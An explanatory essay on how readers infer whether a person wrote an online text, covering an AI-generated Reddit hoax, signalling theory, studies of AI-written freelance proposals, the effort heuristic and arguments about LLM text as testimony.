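# How readers judge whether a person wrote an online text, and what effort and voice tell them

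## What readers used to infer from a written text

Much of what people read online comes from strangers, including forum posts, product reviews and comments. Readers often know nothing else about the writer, so they have long used the text to judge the person. Careful wording suggested that the writer had made an effort, and a distinctive style suggested a particular individual. Readers could also generally assume that a person had written the text, as the linguist Rodriguez Louro (2026) points out in *Can you teach yourself to detect AI writing?*. That assumption weakened after November 2022, when OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT and anyone could get fluent text on almost any subject within seconds. Readers now have to judge separately whether a person wrote a text, whether effort went into it and whether to believe it, because the answers can differ.

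### A post by an unknown author

At the start of January 2026, a new Reddit account named Trowaway_whistleblow published a 586-word post. The writer claimed to be a software engineer about to leave an unnamed food delivery company. The writer said the company slowed down standard deliveries to make priority orders look faster, and gave each driver a "desperation score". Drivers who accepted every $3 order late at night would score high and stop seeing better-paid orders. The post received 86,000 upvotes, and a screenshot of it drew more than 36 million views on X, according to Platformer's *Debunking the AI food delivery hoax that fooled Reddit*.

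Someone who came across such a post before 2022 could reasonably have concluded four things from the writing alone:

- Somebody had spent time on it, because orderly, detailed prose takes most people a while to produce.
- The writer knew something about the subject, since an outsider would have struggled to invent so many specific practices.
- The writer meant it. Few people would labour over a long accusation that they did not care about.
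- The writer could answer questions, because whoever had put the details in could presumably explain them.

These conclusions were never certain. Casey Newton, the journalist behind Platformer, mentions the forged documents about George W. Bush's military service that the American programme *60 Minutes* aired in 2004. But forgery used to take more work than most people would do for a prank. When Newton contacted the Reddit author, he received a photograph of an Uber Eats employee badge and then an 18-page technical report full of charts and formulas, which at first convinced him. He writes that for most of his career such a report would have seemed credible largely because it took so long to put together. AI tools can now produce the report in minutes and the badge in seconds. Theorists use the term "costly signal" for an action that is hard to fake, and *Undermining Mental Proof* (Wojtowicz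 and DeDeo, 2024) uses "mental proof" for actions that certify what is in somebody's mind.

Ordinary checking discredited the story. Google's chatbot Gemini, which can recognise a hidden watermark in images that Google's models produce, found one in the badge. A former engineer at a ride-sharing company pointed out mistakes in the report. According to Engadget's *Viral Reddit post critical of food delivery apps may have been AI-generated*, the badge also said "Uber Eats" where "Uber" would have been expected. Executives of DoorDash and Uber Eats denied the allegations. When Newton asked for a name and a LinkedIn profile, the author said goodbye and deleted the messaging account.

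The evidence about the post is weaker than the evidence about the badge. Slashdot's *Viral Reddit Post About Food Delivery Apps Was an AI Scam* quotes the technology site The Verge, which judged the text "probably" AI-generated. Several Reddit users noticed that the post was in much better English than the author's replies to comments. The author could have had help with the post from a chatbot or a friend.

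The programming language Rust depends on outside contributors, who propose changes to its code in pull requests. Nelson (2026), in *rust-lang/rust is adopting an LLM policy*, writes that reviewers used to infer from a polished pull request that a person had put time and understanding into it and might want to join the project and learn from its members. Reviewers were therefore reluctant to close a pull request, even a flawed one. Nelson now considers none of these signals reliable.

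Oxide, a computer company, describes a kind of social contract between writers and readers in its guidance to staff. Writing takes more work than reading, so a reader who struggles with a difficult passage can assume that the writer understood it, and has a reason to keep trying. If the writer has barely read the passage, the reader may be trying to understand something that makes no sense.

### What a language model does to these inferences

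A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word or fragment of a word. During training, an automatic procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers so that the actual continuation of each passage becomes more probable. To write, the program calculates a probability for every fragment that could follow, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Chatbots are LLMs trained further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. Bao, Rong and colleagues (2025) explain in *Decoupling Content and Expression* that model text tends to contain fewer surprises than human text because the training favours common patterns.

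With AI, an invented account takes the user no more work than a true one, and a long text takes hardly more than a short one. Rodriguez Louro describes what happened to a reporter for The Atlantic after a car crash in Johannesburg. The other driver was frantic and incoherent at the scene, but sent a long, polished message half an hour later. A reader who took the message's length and polish as signs of composure and care would have misjudged the driver.

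Each of the four old conclusions can fail independently of the others. A contributor may spend a whole evening on a pull request with an LLM and still not understand the code. Nelson describes contributors who answer a reviewer's comments by pasting them into an LLM and pasting its reply back. The reviewer can reach a person but learns nothing about what that person thinks. Some pull requests now come from autonomous agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, so there is nobody to ask. The Reddit author did get in touch, nine minutes after Newton's first message, but the story was still fabricated.

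Knowing who chose the words of a text does not settle whether to believe it. The essay *AI;DR* (2026) describes a writer who gives a model their own notes and research, dictates rough sections, discards many of the suggestions and rewrites until the piece sounds right. That writer has put in time, knows the subject and will stand by every claim, though much of the wording may have come from a program. Somebody else can type a hotel review by hand in forty seconds without having stayed at the hotel.

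### Human or AI ideas, human or AI prose

Bao and colleagues separate the content of a text from its expression. Either can come from a person or from a model, which gives four combinations. A complaint about a late delivery could take any of these forms:

| | Human prose | AI prose |
|---|---|---|
| **Human ideas** | The customer works out the complaint and types it. | The customer jots down what happened, and an LLM turns the notes into paragraphs. |
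| **AI ideas** | An LLM supplies the grievances, and the customer puts them in their own words. | The customer asks for "a complaint about a late delivery" and posts the result. |

Which combinations of human and AI ideas and prose people object to depends on the setting. Bao and colleagues note that academic conferences and journals usually accept papers that an LLM has polished but reject papers that one has fabricated, while a teacher of writing may want no AI involvement at all. The researchers consider AI content the more serious risk because it may be false or biased, and think AI expression mainly affects the reader's experience. To study the combinations, they collected student essays, introductions to scientific papers, stories and news articles written by people. They had LLMs polish or reorganise those texts and write new ones from the same titles or prompts. To produce texts with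 AI ideas and human prose, they made the generated texts more human-like, partly through human editing and partly by prompting models to vary their language or imitate a human sample. Some of the "human" expression in those texts therefore also came from a machine.

Some writers deny that a text's ideas can be separated from its wording. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Why you should almost never use AI to write anything*, argues that writing is an essential part of thinking. On this view, a person who gives an AI detailed bullet points has not finished thinking, because choosing the sentences would have forced decisions that the bullet points left open. Oxide adds that if a program generated the prose, readers may doubt that the ideas came from a person. But *AI;DR* observes that audiences long accepted speechwriters and ghostwritten memoirs when the ideas and the responsibility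 belonged to the named person. The objection probably matters more for some texts than for others. A customer reporting that food came two hours late loses little by leaving the phrasing to a machine, but in a philosophical argument, changing the wording often changes the claim.

Mixed text is text to which both a person and a model contributed wording or ideas. It covers two of the four cells, along with much text that fits no cell neatly because people and models often take turns. A person may write a draft, ask a model for changes, reject half of them and then borrow an argument from its reply. Bao and colleagues concede that their levels are hard to apply to such a process and offer them as a way to think about it.

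Slop, in writing, is generated text that somebody publishes in quantity with little human thought or checking. In *Defective, Amplified, Contested*, Li and Banks (2026) found that users of the anonymous forum 4chan used the word from 2010 onwards as an insult for lazily made films and the like, and later applied it to AI-generated images. Merriam-Webster made it the word of the year for 2025, defining it as low-quality digital content "produced usually in quantity by means of artificial intelligence" (Fortune, *The word of the year is slop, Merriam-Webster says*, 2025). Oxford's word of the year for 2026, "slopaganda", derives from it (Oxford University Press, *Oxford Word of the Year 2026*, 2026).

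*Why Slop Matters* (Kommers, Duede and colleagues, 2026) identifies three typical features of slop: it seems competent but has little substance, it takes far less effort than the same thing would without AI, and it is suited to mass production. The paper also argues that slop can meet real demand for content that nobody would otherwise make. Calling something slop is a judgement about quality and care, not a finding about who wrote it. *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2025) points out that people can perceive human-written text as slop, and that plenty of AI text does not read that way. Some of the Reddit users whom Li and Banks studied made the same distinction and defended good AI work against the label, though their discussions were mostly about videos and images.

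### Cues, tells and error rates

Readers have to infer where a text came from using cues, which are features of the text or its setting that they take as evidence of who or what wrote it. A spelling mistake, a new account or an anecdote about a sick dog can all be cues. A tell is a cue that readers take as a sign of machine writing, such as the verb "delve" or a tidy list of three. Voice, the habits of wording, emphasis and judgement by which readers recognise a particular writer, can be a cue that a person wrote the text. A detector is software that estimates whether AI wrote a text, or how much of it.

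Three numbers describe how well a cue or detector distinguishes AI-written texts from human-written ones. The true positive rate is the share of AI-written texts that a reader or detector correctly identifies. The false positive rate is the share of human-written texts that they wrongly call AI-written. The likelihood ratio is the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate. It is how many times more often the cue, or a verdict of "AI-written", occurs with AI texts than with human ones.

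Suppose a reader has 100 texts by people and 100 by AI, and calls a text AI-written whenever it contains a certain phrase that chatbots often use.

| Rule the reader follows | AI texts called AI, of 100 | Human texts called AI, of 100 | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The phrase appears | 40 | 4 | 10 |
| The phrase appears, after people have picked it up | 40 | 20 | 2 |
| The phrase appears, after chatbots have also cut back on it | 20 | 20 | 1 |
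| Call every text AI | 100 | 100 | 1 |

In the first row, 44 texts contain the phrase and AI wrote 40 of them, so a reader who accuses those texts of being by AI is right about 91% of the time. That falls to 67% in the second row. In the third row, the phrase is equally common in both kinds of text, so finding it doesn't help the reader, whose chance of being right stays at 50%. The phrase is just as useless in the last row despite a perfect true positive rate, so a true positive rate means little without the false positive rate.

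The proportion of AI texts also matters. On a forum where AI wrote 100 of 1,000 posts, the first rule would flag 40 AI posts and 36 human ones, so nearly half of the flagged posts would be by people. The absence of the phrase doesn't show that a person wrote a text either, because 60 of every 100 AI texts lack it.

Real tells change in the way the table describes. The em dash became the best known, but Rodriguez Louro cites a writer who gave one prompt to six chatbots and got eight em dashes in 573 words from ChatGPT and none from Gemini or Meta AI. Developers also update their models often, so a tell may disappear within months. According to *AI;DR*, writers who know the tells remove them, while human writing that involves AI at any stage becomes more like AI writing.

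Rodriguez Louro advises looking for an accumulation of clues. This is sound because the likelihood ratios of independent cues multiply, so two cues with ratios of 3 have a combined ratio of 9. But cues tend to occur together. A person who learned a formal style at school may use several at once, and multiplying their ratios then overstates the evidence. Nelson tells Rust's reviewers that "style is not evidence" and asks them not to accuse anyone. That is too strong as a statistical claim, since a cue with a ratio of 10 is evidence, but it is easier to defend as a rule about accusing people, given how many of the accused would be innocent.

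### The spread of "ai;dr"

Many readers no longer wait for good evidence before deciding that AI wrote a text. The abbreviation "ai;dr" ("AI; didn't read") adapts the older "tl;dr" ("too long; didn't read"). The earliest example found by members of the American Dialect Society's mailing list, quoted in Horn (2026), in *Initialism*, is a post of 4 September 2024 on the social network Mastodon. A user called holothuroid jokingly proposed it as an extension of the "tl;dr" standard, along with "pw;dr" for paywalled articles, but hardly anyone took it up.

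In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher, resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a long public letter. *AI;DR* traces the revival of the term "ai;dr" to a reply on Threads by the developer David Minnigerode, who called the letter "definitely tl;dr" and "also kinda ai;dr". The only reason he gave was that some of the sentences made him wince. On 11 February a Bluesky user urged everyone to adopt the term, in a post that O'Toole (2026) recorded for the mailing list in *Initialism*. A blog post titled "ai;dr" then reached the front page of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. Its author, who goes by Sid, asked why anyone should read what somebody else "couldn't be bothered to write". Landymore quoted the line in *There's a Grim New Expression*, on the news site Futurism. By the end of the month the magazine Fast Company was describing an era of "AI unless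 proven otherwise".

*AI;DR* treats the delay of about eighteen months as informative, because a shorthand for refusing suspected machine text becomes useful only once people suspect it everywhere. The complaint also shifts from the time a text would take to read ("tl;dr"), which anyone can judge from its length, to where the text came from ("ai;dr"), which readers usually have to guess. In *It's AI, so I Didn't Read*, Alberto sympathises with the impulse but thinks the people keenest to use the phrase are the worst placed to apply it, since skill at spotting AI text roughly increases with experience of producing it.

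## How effort in writing works as a signal, and what cheap text does to it

Sid's complaint about reading what somebody "couldn't be bothered to write" contains two objections. The first is that a text that took no work gives readers little evidence about the person who posted it. The second is that the writer expects readers to spend time that the writer did not. Answering one objection may not answer the other. Economists have mostly studied the first, effort as evidence, and their standard model long predates chatbots.

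### When effort separates able writers from the rest

An employer usually finds out how good a worker is only after hiring. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, treated hiring as an investment under uncertainty and asked how an applicant could convince the employer beforehand. In the usual example, a degree can be informative even if the student learned nothing useful, provided that productive people find it easier to get one. The same reasoning applies to writing.

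Suppose freelance programmers apply for a job by sending a short proposal. Some are able and some are less able, and the employer cannot tell which is which. Any of them can tailor the proposal to the job, for instance by explaining how they would deal with an awkward requirement. Call the amount of tailoring e. The model needs three more quantities:

- a is what a unit of tailoring costs an able applicant in time and trouble.
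- b is what the same unit costs a less able applicant. It is larger than a, because somebody who half understands the job description needs longer to say anything sensible about it.
- V is what an applicant gains by looking able.

The employer treats anyone whose proposal reaches a certain level of tailoring, e, as able. An able applicant will tailor that much if the burden of doing so, a·e, is at most the gain, V. A less able applicant will not tailor that much if their burden, b·e, is at least V. Both conditions hold when e is between V/b and V/a.

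With V = 10, a = 2 and b = 4, any level from 2.5 to 5 separates the two groups:

| Tailoring the employer requires | Cost to an able applicant | Cost to a less able applicant | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 8 | Both groups tailor, and the employer learns nothing |
| 3 | 6 | 12 | Only able applicants tailor |
| 4 | 8 | 16 | Only able applicants tailor |
| 6 | 12 | 24 | Nobody tailors |

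At a level of 3, every tailored proposal comes from an able programmer, so the employer's rule stays correct. Nobody has a reason to behave differently, which economists call an equilibrium.

The tailoring need not make anyone a better programmer. An able applicant spends 6 just to be recognised as able, and would spend 8 if the employer set the bar at 4, although the employer would learn no more. The economist Autor (2016), in the lecture note *Education, Human Capital, and Labor Market Signaling*, concludes more generally that a market can produce too much information, because the information people disclose may not be worth the resources they use to disclose it.

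A signal can also be honest without being hard for the honest sender to produce, as long as it would be too hard for a pretender. If a were zero, able applicants would tailor without effort, and a bar of 3 would still keep the others out. Biologists who study animal signals first supposed that honest signals must be demanding to produce, but later came to a similar view. Some people write well quickly and enjoy it, and their pages were informative because other people could not produce the same thing as easily.

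If everyone has an LLM, the effort needed for each unit of tailoring might fall to 0.10 for able applicants and 0.11 for the others. To keep out the less able, an employer would have to require more than 90.9 units (10 divided by 0.11), and able applicants would be willing to go up to 100. In theory, a requirement between those two levels would still separate the groups. But a proposal that already deals with every requirement in the job description cannot become any more tailored. If that ceiling is 10 units, a less able applicant can reach it with 1.10 of effort and stands to gain 10. Everyone then sends a fully tailored proposal, and the employer again has to guess who is able. Length has no such ceiling, but an employer who required ninety pages from each applicant would have far more to read.

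In that example, costs fell and the gap between the two groups narrowed, and either change alone can weaken the signal. If costs had stayed high but the gap had narrowed, to 4 and 4.40, only levels between about 2.3 and 2.5 would separate the groups, and the employer would have to choose the required level almost exactly. If the able had kept their twofold advantage but costs had fallen to 0.20 and 0.40, the separating levels would run from 25 to 50, again out of reach. A large enough fall in cost is therefore enough to ruin a signal that has a ceiling, even if able people remain much better at producing it.

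### What makes a signal look costly

Readers do not see what a text took to write, so they estimate it from the page. According to *Overcoming listener skepticism* (Chaudhry and Wald, 2022), a speaker can convince doubtful listeners by visibly sacrificing something to send a message, whether time, effort, emotion or reputation. Three qualities make a message seem like this kind of signal: it is hard to fake, the audience can verify it, and the sender gives something up. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (Zhu and Molnar, 2025) gives the example of a handwritten apology, which is harder to fake than a text message, easier to verify, and slower to produce.

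Zhu and Molnar argue that generative AI weakens all three qualities. Anyone can now produce a message in any style for any audience, with little sacrifice of time. The loss of verification is perhaps the least obvious, because people could always cheat. For example, a candidate could get an experienced colleague to write the cover letter, and an apology could follow a template. But a reader who suspects plagiarism can look for the original, and a generated letter doesn't have one.

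Spence's model concerns how hard a signal actually is to produce, while these three qualities concern how hard it looks to produce. The two can differ for a while, as they did with the fake whistleblower's 18-page report. Until readers adjust, people who send easily made imitations do better than they would before or after this period.

### Job proposals before and after ChatGPT

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, looked for Spence's mechanism on Freelancer.com, a large online marketplace where employers post short jobs and workers worldwide compete for them. Each applicant names a price, called a bid, and writes a proposal. The researchers used 2.7 million applications to about 61,000 coding jobs from January 2021 to July 2024, with budgets between $30 and $250. They split the data at the release of ChatGPT. In April 2023 the platform also introduced its own AI tool, which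 writes a proposal from the job description and the worker's profile with one click. The platform recorded which applicants used the tool, but employers could not see this.

To measure tailoring, the researchers had an LLM grade each proposal 0, 1 or 2 on nine criteria. Five job-specific criteria covered whether the worker had evidently read the description, avoided stock phrases, understood the task's goal, understood its difficulty and shown some initiative. The other four were relevant skills, relevant experience, clear English and a professional tone, and a generic letter could earn full marks on them. The job-specific criteria counted double, and the final score ran from 0 to 18. Workers who reused an earlier proposal with less than 4% of it changed got zero on the job-specific criteria. The researchers compared some of the grades with those of human readers, and the LLM disagreed with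 a person no more than two people disagreed with each other.

The researchers measured effort as the time between a worker's first click on the job description and the submission of the proposal. Before ChatGPT, this averaged about a minute and a half, and half of the measured applications took under 45 seconds. The measure is rough, since a worker may answer the phone in between, and the researchers could obtain it for only about 70% of applications. Still, it shows that even a small effort can distinguish applicants if most of them are unwilling to make it.

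Before ChatGPT, the data fitted Spence's model well. A proposal that scored one standard deviation higher (a standard deviation is a typical distance from the average) improved an applicant's chance of being hired as much as cutting the bid by about $26. Bids had a standard deviation of about $66. Employers were paying for the job-specific points. The researchers found no reliable sign that employers would pay more for the other four, including clear English, so polish alone helped an applicant little. The same worker also tended to score higher on proposals that took longer, so the link between time and score is unlikely to come merely from careful people being better writers. Among workers who got the job, those who had spent more time on the proposal were more likely to finish with a five-star rating.

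The relationships then weakened or disappeared:

| | Before ChatGPT | From late March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average tailoring score, out of 18 | 5.2 | 7.5 overall, 11.9 with the platform's tool |
| Cut in bid worth as much as one standard deviation more tailoring | $26 | $15 |
| Time spent and tailoring | More time, higher score | With the tool: more time, lower score |
| Tailoring and five-star completion | Higher score, better chance | No detectable link |

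The reversal in the third row applies only to proposals written with the platform's tool. For other proposals, more time still went with a higher score, though the link for any given worker was weaker than before. The reversal may have occurred because the tool's drafts already mentioned everything in the job description, so workers who spent time rewriting them mostly removed such references. An employer who chose the most tailored of the tool-written proposals would have tended to choose the workers who had spent the least time on them.

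Galdin and Silbert found that tailoring scores varied more after ChatGPT than before, so similarity among proposals doesn't explain why employers lost interest. Employers could still see which proposals were better tailored, but they could no longer learn much about the applicants from that. Time spent on the application, which employers cannot see, still predicted a good result.

Those results are all observations, but the paper's best-known figures come from a simulation. The researchers built a mathematical model of the market and estimated it from the data before ChatGPT. They then simulated a market without the signal, where writing takes no effort and employers know only an applicant's bid, reputation, country and time of arrival. Employers in this market hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often, and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often. The average winning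 bid fell by 5%. Price became more important, and abler workers tended to need higher prices, so able workers who were also expensive lost the most. Their chance of being hired fell by 24%.

In the simulation, the harm came mainly from a change in who got the work. The combined gains of workers and employers fell by only about 1%, because applicants no longer spent time on proposals and employers paid less for the weaker workers they got. This is close to Autor's point about signals that use up nearly as much value as they provide.

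The 19% calls for caution because nobody tested these workers' programming. The researchers inferred each worker's ability from the bid and the time spent on the proposal, assuming that more able workers find such effort easier. That assumption is reasonable because effort predicted five-star ratings, but it means that the simulation assumes Spence's mechanism and calculates how much depends on it. The simulation also removes the signal entirely, whereas employers in the real market still gave it some weight in 2024.

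### What employers turned to instead

In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2026) studied the same platform with a different design. They analyzed 5.8 million applications for about 114,000 jobs in web programming and internet marketing, from January to September 2023. The AI tool was available only to workers on the more expensive membership plans, and the platform had not announced it in advance. The researchers could therefore compare changes in applications between workers who got the tool and those who did not. GPT-4, a much improved model behind ChatGPT, had come out about a month before the tool, and the comparison depends on its effects having settled by then.

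They measured tailoring by how much vocabulary a proposal shared with the job description, giving unusual words more weight. This is cruder than having an LLM grade the proposals, since a worker could score well by repeating the description. But before the tool arrived, workers whose proposals were one standard deviation more tailored were about 17% more likely to be hired.

Using the tool raised a proposal's tailoring by about 1.3 standard deviations. Workers whose earlier proposals were the least tailored gained the most from access to it. In terms of Spence's model, the tool reduced the effort of tailoring for everybody and narrowed the gap between a and b.

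After the launch, the correlation between tailoring and callbacks (private conversations the employer started with an applicant) fell by 52%, and the correlation with job offers disappeared. The decline began within the first month. It was 51% among employers who had hired on the platform before and 29% among those who had not. Employers had few chances to learn from repeated hiring, so the experienced ones may have already known what a normal set of proposals looked like before the launch.

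The link between tailoring and callbacks also weakened among applicants who did not use the tool, by 36% compared with 70% for proposals written with it. Some of these applicants may have used ChatGPT instead. But anyone who still read the job description and wrote a careful proposal by hand lost part of the reward, because employers could not reliably tell that proposal from a generated one.

Employers relied more on work histories. The link between callbacks and a worker's reputation score, which the platform calculates from past jobs and reviews, became 22% stronger. Cui and colleagues say this may favour established workers over newcomers. They found no clear change in the share of jobs employers filled, the share workers completed, or wages. They suggest that work histories partly made up for what the proposals no longer revealed.

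This is more reassuring than the simulation's result, and which is right depends on how good a substitute a work history is. Galdin and Silbert estimate that reputation and the other visible characteristics account for only about 3% of the differences in ability. If that is right, employers who switch to reputation have almost no way to tell who is abler among people with similar records. Stable completion rates are some evidence against this, but they cover only the first five months and don't measure how well the work was done. Neither study has shown directly that abler people lost jobs.

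Cui and colleagues also found that workers submitted more than three quarters of the tool's drafts within a minute. When the same worker spent about three minutes longer than usual on a draft, the chance of an offer was 0.29 percentage points higher, a large difference given that the average chance was 0.44%. The extra editing may not have caused the offers, since people probably take more trouble over jobs that suit them. But the result suggests that employers still responded to something about the more careful applications, even though a count of matching words no longer captured it.

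### Rating the same work higher because it took longer

In Spence's model, readers use effort to learn about the writer. People also use effort to judge the work itself, especially when they can't easily judge it directly. Kruger and colleagues (2004) named this habit in *The effort heuristic* and demonstrated it by showing people the same work but telling them different lengths of time it had taken.

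In the first experiment, some participants were told that a poet had spent 4 hours on a poem, and others were told 18 hours. Those told 18 hours thought better of the poem and expected a magazine to pay more for it. The second experiment used two paintings by one artist. Half of the participants heard that the first painting took 4 hours and the second 26, and the other half heard the reverse. People tended to prefer whichever painting had supposedly taken longer, and self-described art experts relied on the information as much as the others did. The third experiment used pictures of medieval armour that a blacksmith had supposedly made in either 15 or 110 hours. The effect was larger when the picture was blurred, as one would expect if people rely on effort when they cannot see the quality for themselves.

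In *"The Effort Heuristic" Revisited* (2023), Ziano, Yeung and colleagues reran the first two of these experiments with participants from the online labour site MTurk. They replicated the result for the paintings but not the one for the poem, and a revised poem experiment on the research site Prolific gave mixed results. This weakens the case for applying the effort heuristic to online posts, because the poem was the only piece of writing among the original materials.

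People's beliefs about effort also affect what they conclude from it. In *Of great art and untalented artists*, Cho and Schwarz (2008) prompted some participants to think that good art takes effort and others to think that it takes talent. Only the first group inferred quality from hard work. In *The effort heuristic in little-c evaluations*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues report an "effort-derogation effect" for ordinary amateur drawings, in which effort lowers people's opinion of the work. Similarly, a reader who thinks a good comment should come easily to somebody who knows the subject might think less of one that looks laboured.

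In all of these experiments, the researchers told people how much effort had gone in. Readers of a forum post have to guess from its length, organisation and detail, all of which an LLM produces without effort. Readers who use the heuristic will therefore often credit generated text with hours of work that nobody did. If they learn that the text took a minute, they may mark it down, whatever its quality.

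### Does effort make a text better?

As a rule of thumb, effort is often a sign of quality. The review *Creativity and aesthetic evaluation of AI-generated artworks* defends this heuristic by arguing that, other things being equal, spending a long time revising a paper or book usually makes it better. It adds that inspiration sometimes produces excellent work quickly.

But people overestimate how much their effort improves their work. In one experiment in *Work More, Then Feel More*, participants wrote advertising slogans under conditions that demanded either more or less effort. Those who worked harder rated the quality of their slogans at 4.84 on average, against 3.95 for the others. Twenty-four independent judges rated all 35 slogans on a seven-point scale and found almost no difference between the groups, with averages of 2.54 and 2.48. A slogan is only a few words long, though, and effort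 may improve a longer text more because there is more in it to correct and improve.

Effort also doesn't make a text true. People have spent years on conspiracy theories, while a forum answer with the one command that fixes the reader's computer may have taken ten seconds to type. In a text that makes factual claims, the useful effort goes into research and checking, and the time spent composing sentences is at best an indirect sign of it. A writer who has a model draft a post and then spends two hours verifying it does more to help the reader learn something true than one who spends those two hours on phrasing.

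### Writing time and reading time

The other objection to effortless text is that each reader can spend more time on it than the writer did, and this would remain a problem even if readers could judge quality perfectly. A post of 1,000 words takes about four minutes to read, so 500 readers spend a little over 33 hours on it between them. If the post took three hours to write by hand, the readers together spend about eleven times as long on it as the writer did, but each of them gets the benefit of three hours' work for four minutes of reading. If the writer types a prompt for one minute and posts the result, each reader spends four times as long on the text as the writer did, and the readers together spend 2,000 times as long.

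The same arithmetic shows why editing is a courtesy. Cutting 100 unnecessary words saves each reader 24 seconds, or 200 minutes across 500 readers. The writer could spend an hour finding those words and there would still be a net saving of 140 minutes. If a writer posts generated text without reading it, each reader has to do that work separately. Rust's reviewers face the same imbalance, which is part of the case for some forums' minimum-effort rules.

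Readers can lose less time by giving up early. If all 500 stop after twenty seconds, the total falls to under three hours. But someone who gives up on twenty generated posts before finding one worth reading has still lost almost seven minutes, and producing each additional post takes almost no time or money.

A text that took little effort to write can still be worth reading if it is useful and correct, since readers come for what they can get out of it and the writer's hardship does them no good. Suppose a one-minute prompt yields a clear explanation that saves each of the 500 readers ten minutes of searching. Together they spend 33 hours reading and save over 83 hours of searching. Feeling cheated by that would be as odd as feeling cheated by a train timetable that a computer compiled. But somebody has to check that the explanation is useful and correct, and if the writer hasn't, the 500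 readers must. They could also have typed the prompt themselves and included their own circumstances, so the person posting the answer adds something only by knowing what to ask or by checking the answer.

The courtesy argument is therefore best understood as a reason to expect writers to check and select what they share. It gives readers no reason to prefer a writer who struggled. Some readers also want somebody to answer for a text, because they treat it as testimony, but hours of work alone would not meet that demand.

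### From job proposals to public posts

The evidence from Freelancer.com is unusually good because the platform recorded what employers saw, whom they chose and how the job turned out. A typical forum thread has no comparable record, and few readers find out whether an anonymous post was accurate. How far the results apply elsewhere depends on what the writer wants.

Galdin and Silbert distinguish writing to persuade from writing to inform. Somebody who competes with others to persuade a reader will use an LLM to send the strongest signal available, and the signal loses its value. An LLM may also help somebody who writes to inform give fuller and clearer information. Fake reviews, appeals for money and posts that compete for upvotes resemble job proposals. An explanation of how to replace a bicycle chain is different because the reader can test it.

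A comment that engages with the particular post above it is probably the closest equivalent to a tailored proposal. Such comments used to show that somebody had at least read the post. An LLM can now produce one from the post's text, just as the platform's tool produced proposals from job descriptions, so these comments probably lose information in the same way. The effect on long essays is less certain. An LLM saves much more time on a text that used to take a day than on one that took ninety seconds, but an essay also leaves more room for knowledge that a model would not supply unprompted, so it may be able to tell readers more about its writer than a comment can.

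Freelancer.com also limits how many applications a worker can send each month. Cui and colleagues mention this as a possible reason applications did not surge when the tool arrived. Most forums don't limit posts this tightly, so text that takes little effort to write can also increase the number of posts readers have to sort through.

When writing became a less useful signal, employers still had years of reviews to rely on. Cui and colleagues warn that the loss could be worse for people applying for their first job or to university, where such records are weaker or missing. Online, a long posting history can partly replace the signal for regular members of a community, but not for a genuine whistleblower who has good reason to post from a new account. Before text became easy to generate, a detailed and careful post was one of the few ways such a person could show strangers that there was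 something to investigate.

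## Why a writer's own voice can matter to readers beyond the content

Readers who follow a forum for a few years get to know some of its members by how they write. One always mentions what things cost, and another apologises before disagreeing at length. Readers can learn things from a voice like that which a summary of the post would leave out.

A writer's voice can be evidence of their experience. Somebody who has worked in restaurants will probably write "covers" rather than "customers", and may complain about the dishwasher more than the chef. Outsiders can pick up the vocabulary, but they seldom know which complaints insiders bother to make. Voice also helps readers connect a post to the writer's earlier ones. They mainly use the username for this, but a sudden change of manner can alert regular readers that somebody else, or a program, is now writing under a name they trust. Word choice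 and emphasis also reflect how the writer thinks. Two campers may agree that a tent is good, but if one of them spends four sentences on the zip, readers learn what that camper worries about and can decide whether they share the worry.

All of this depends on the writer having chosen the words. A perfect imitation would look the same to readers, but it would not be evidence of any of it.

### TsviBT's argument

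TsviBT, a user of the discussion forum LessWrong, argues in *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025) that readers lose something when a model writes. The piece begins with an objection. Suppose two people think quite differently but publish identical texts. Readers see only the text, so the difference in thinking apparently cannot matter to them. In statistical terms, the text would "screen off" the thought, meaning that once readers knew the text, they would learn nothing more from knowing the thought.

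TsviBT replies that how readers should interpret a text depends on the process that produced it. For example, suppose 20 of a town's 100 hotels are noisy, and a guest reviews each hotel. The guests complain about noise at 16 of the noisy hotels and 4 of the quiet ones, so 80% of their complaints are correct. Someone who has never visited the town could get the same complaint from a chatbot, but they would be as likely to post it about any given quiet hotel as about any given noisy one, so it would be correct only 20% of the time.

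One LessWrong reader objected that two long texts are not identical by chance, so some process must have shaped both. That is a good point about proofs, where the same facts constrain anyone who gets the answer right, but a person can easily write a complaint about noise without knowing the facts.

The essay then argues that people rely on reputation because they cannot easily check most of what others tell them, especially expert opinions and personal experiences. They keep track of who has been right and about what, which works only if those who publish a claim accept the credit or blame for it. When writers disown a mistake by saying they were only posting LLM output, TsviBT compares them to people who falsify their accounts.

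Readers also need to be able to ask writers where their claims come from. In one of the essay's examples, David thinks the group should ostracise Alice because Carol calls her a liar and Bob calls her a cheat. If Carol and Bob are both relying on Eve, David has one witness, not two, and he can find this out by asking them. Generated text often presents claims without a source, so several posts can look like independent agreement when they are not. Readers could question a chatbot about the claims, but its answer would be new text that would not tell them why the person who posted the original believed it, if that person did.

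Awkward wording can be useful too. TsviBT wants to read people who have noticed something true and are struggling to express it, even if what they write is literally incorrect, because readers may be able to work out what they meant. For example, a gardener might write that the soil "goes tired" on the north side of the plot. A reader who knows about drainage could recognise the problem and ask about it, but would have little to ask about if a model had changed the phrase to "soil fertility varies across the plot". A doctoral student who replied to the essay similarly complained that their supervisor kept putting rough mathematical ideas through an LLM and sending back garbled versions that looked more like an academic paper.

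TsviBT concludes that people should not share LLM text as if somebody had written it, and tries to rule out the likely exceptions. If the text contains nothing surprising, there is no reason to post it. If it contains something surprising that the poster has not investigated, the poster doesn't know whether it is right. A poster who has investigated it could write something better.

The last step is the weakest. As another reader replied, making text readable is a separate skill, and many people who know a subject thoroughly lack it. The first step is also doubtful, since what is obvious to the person posting may be new to the reader.

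### Whether a mind stands behind the text, and whose

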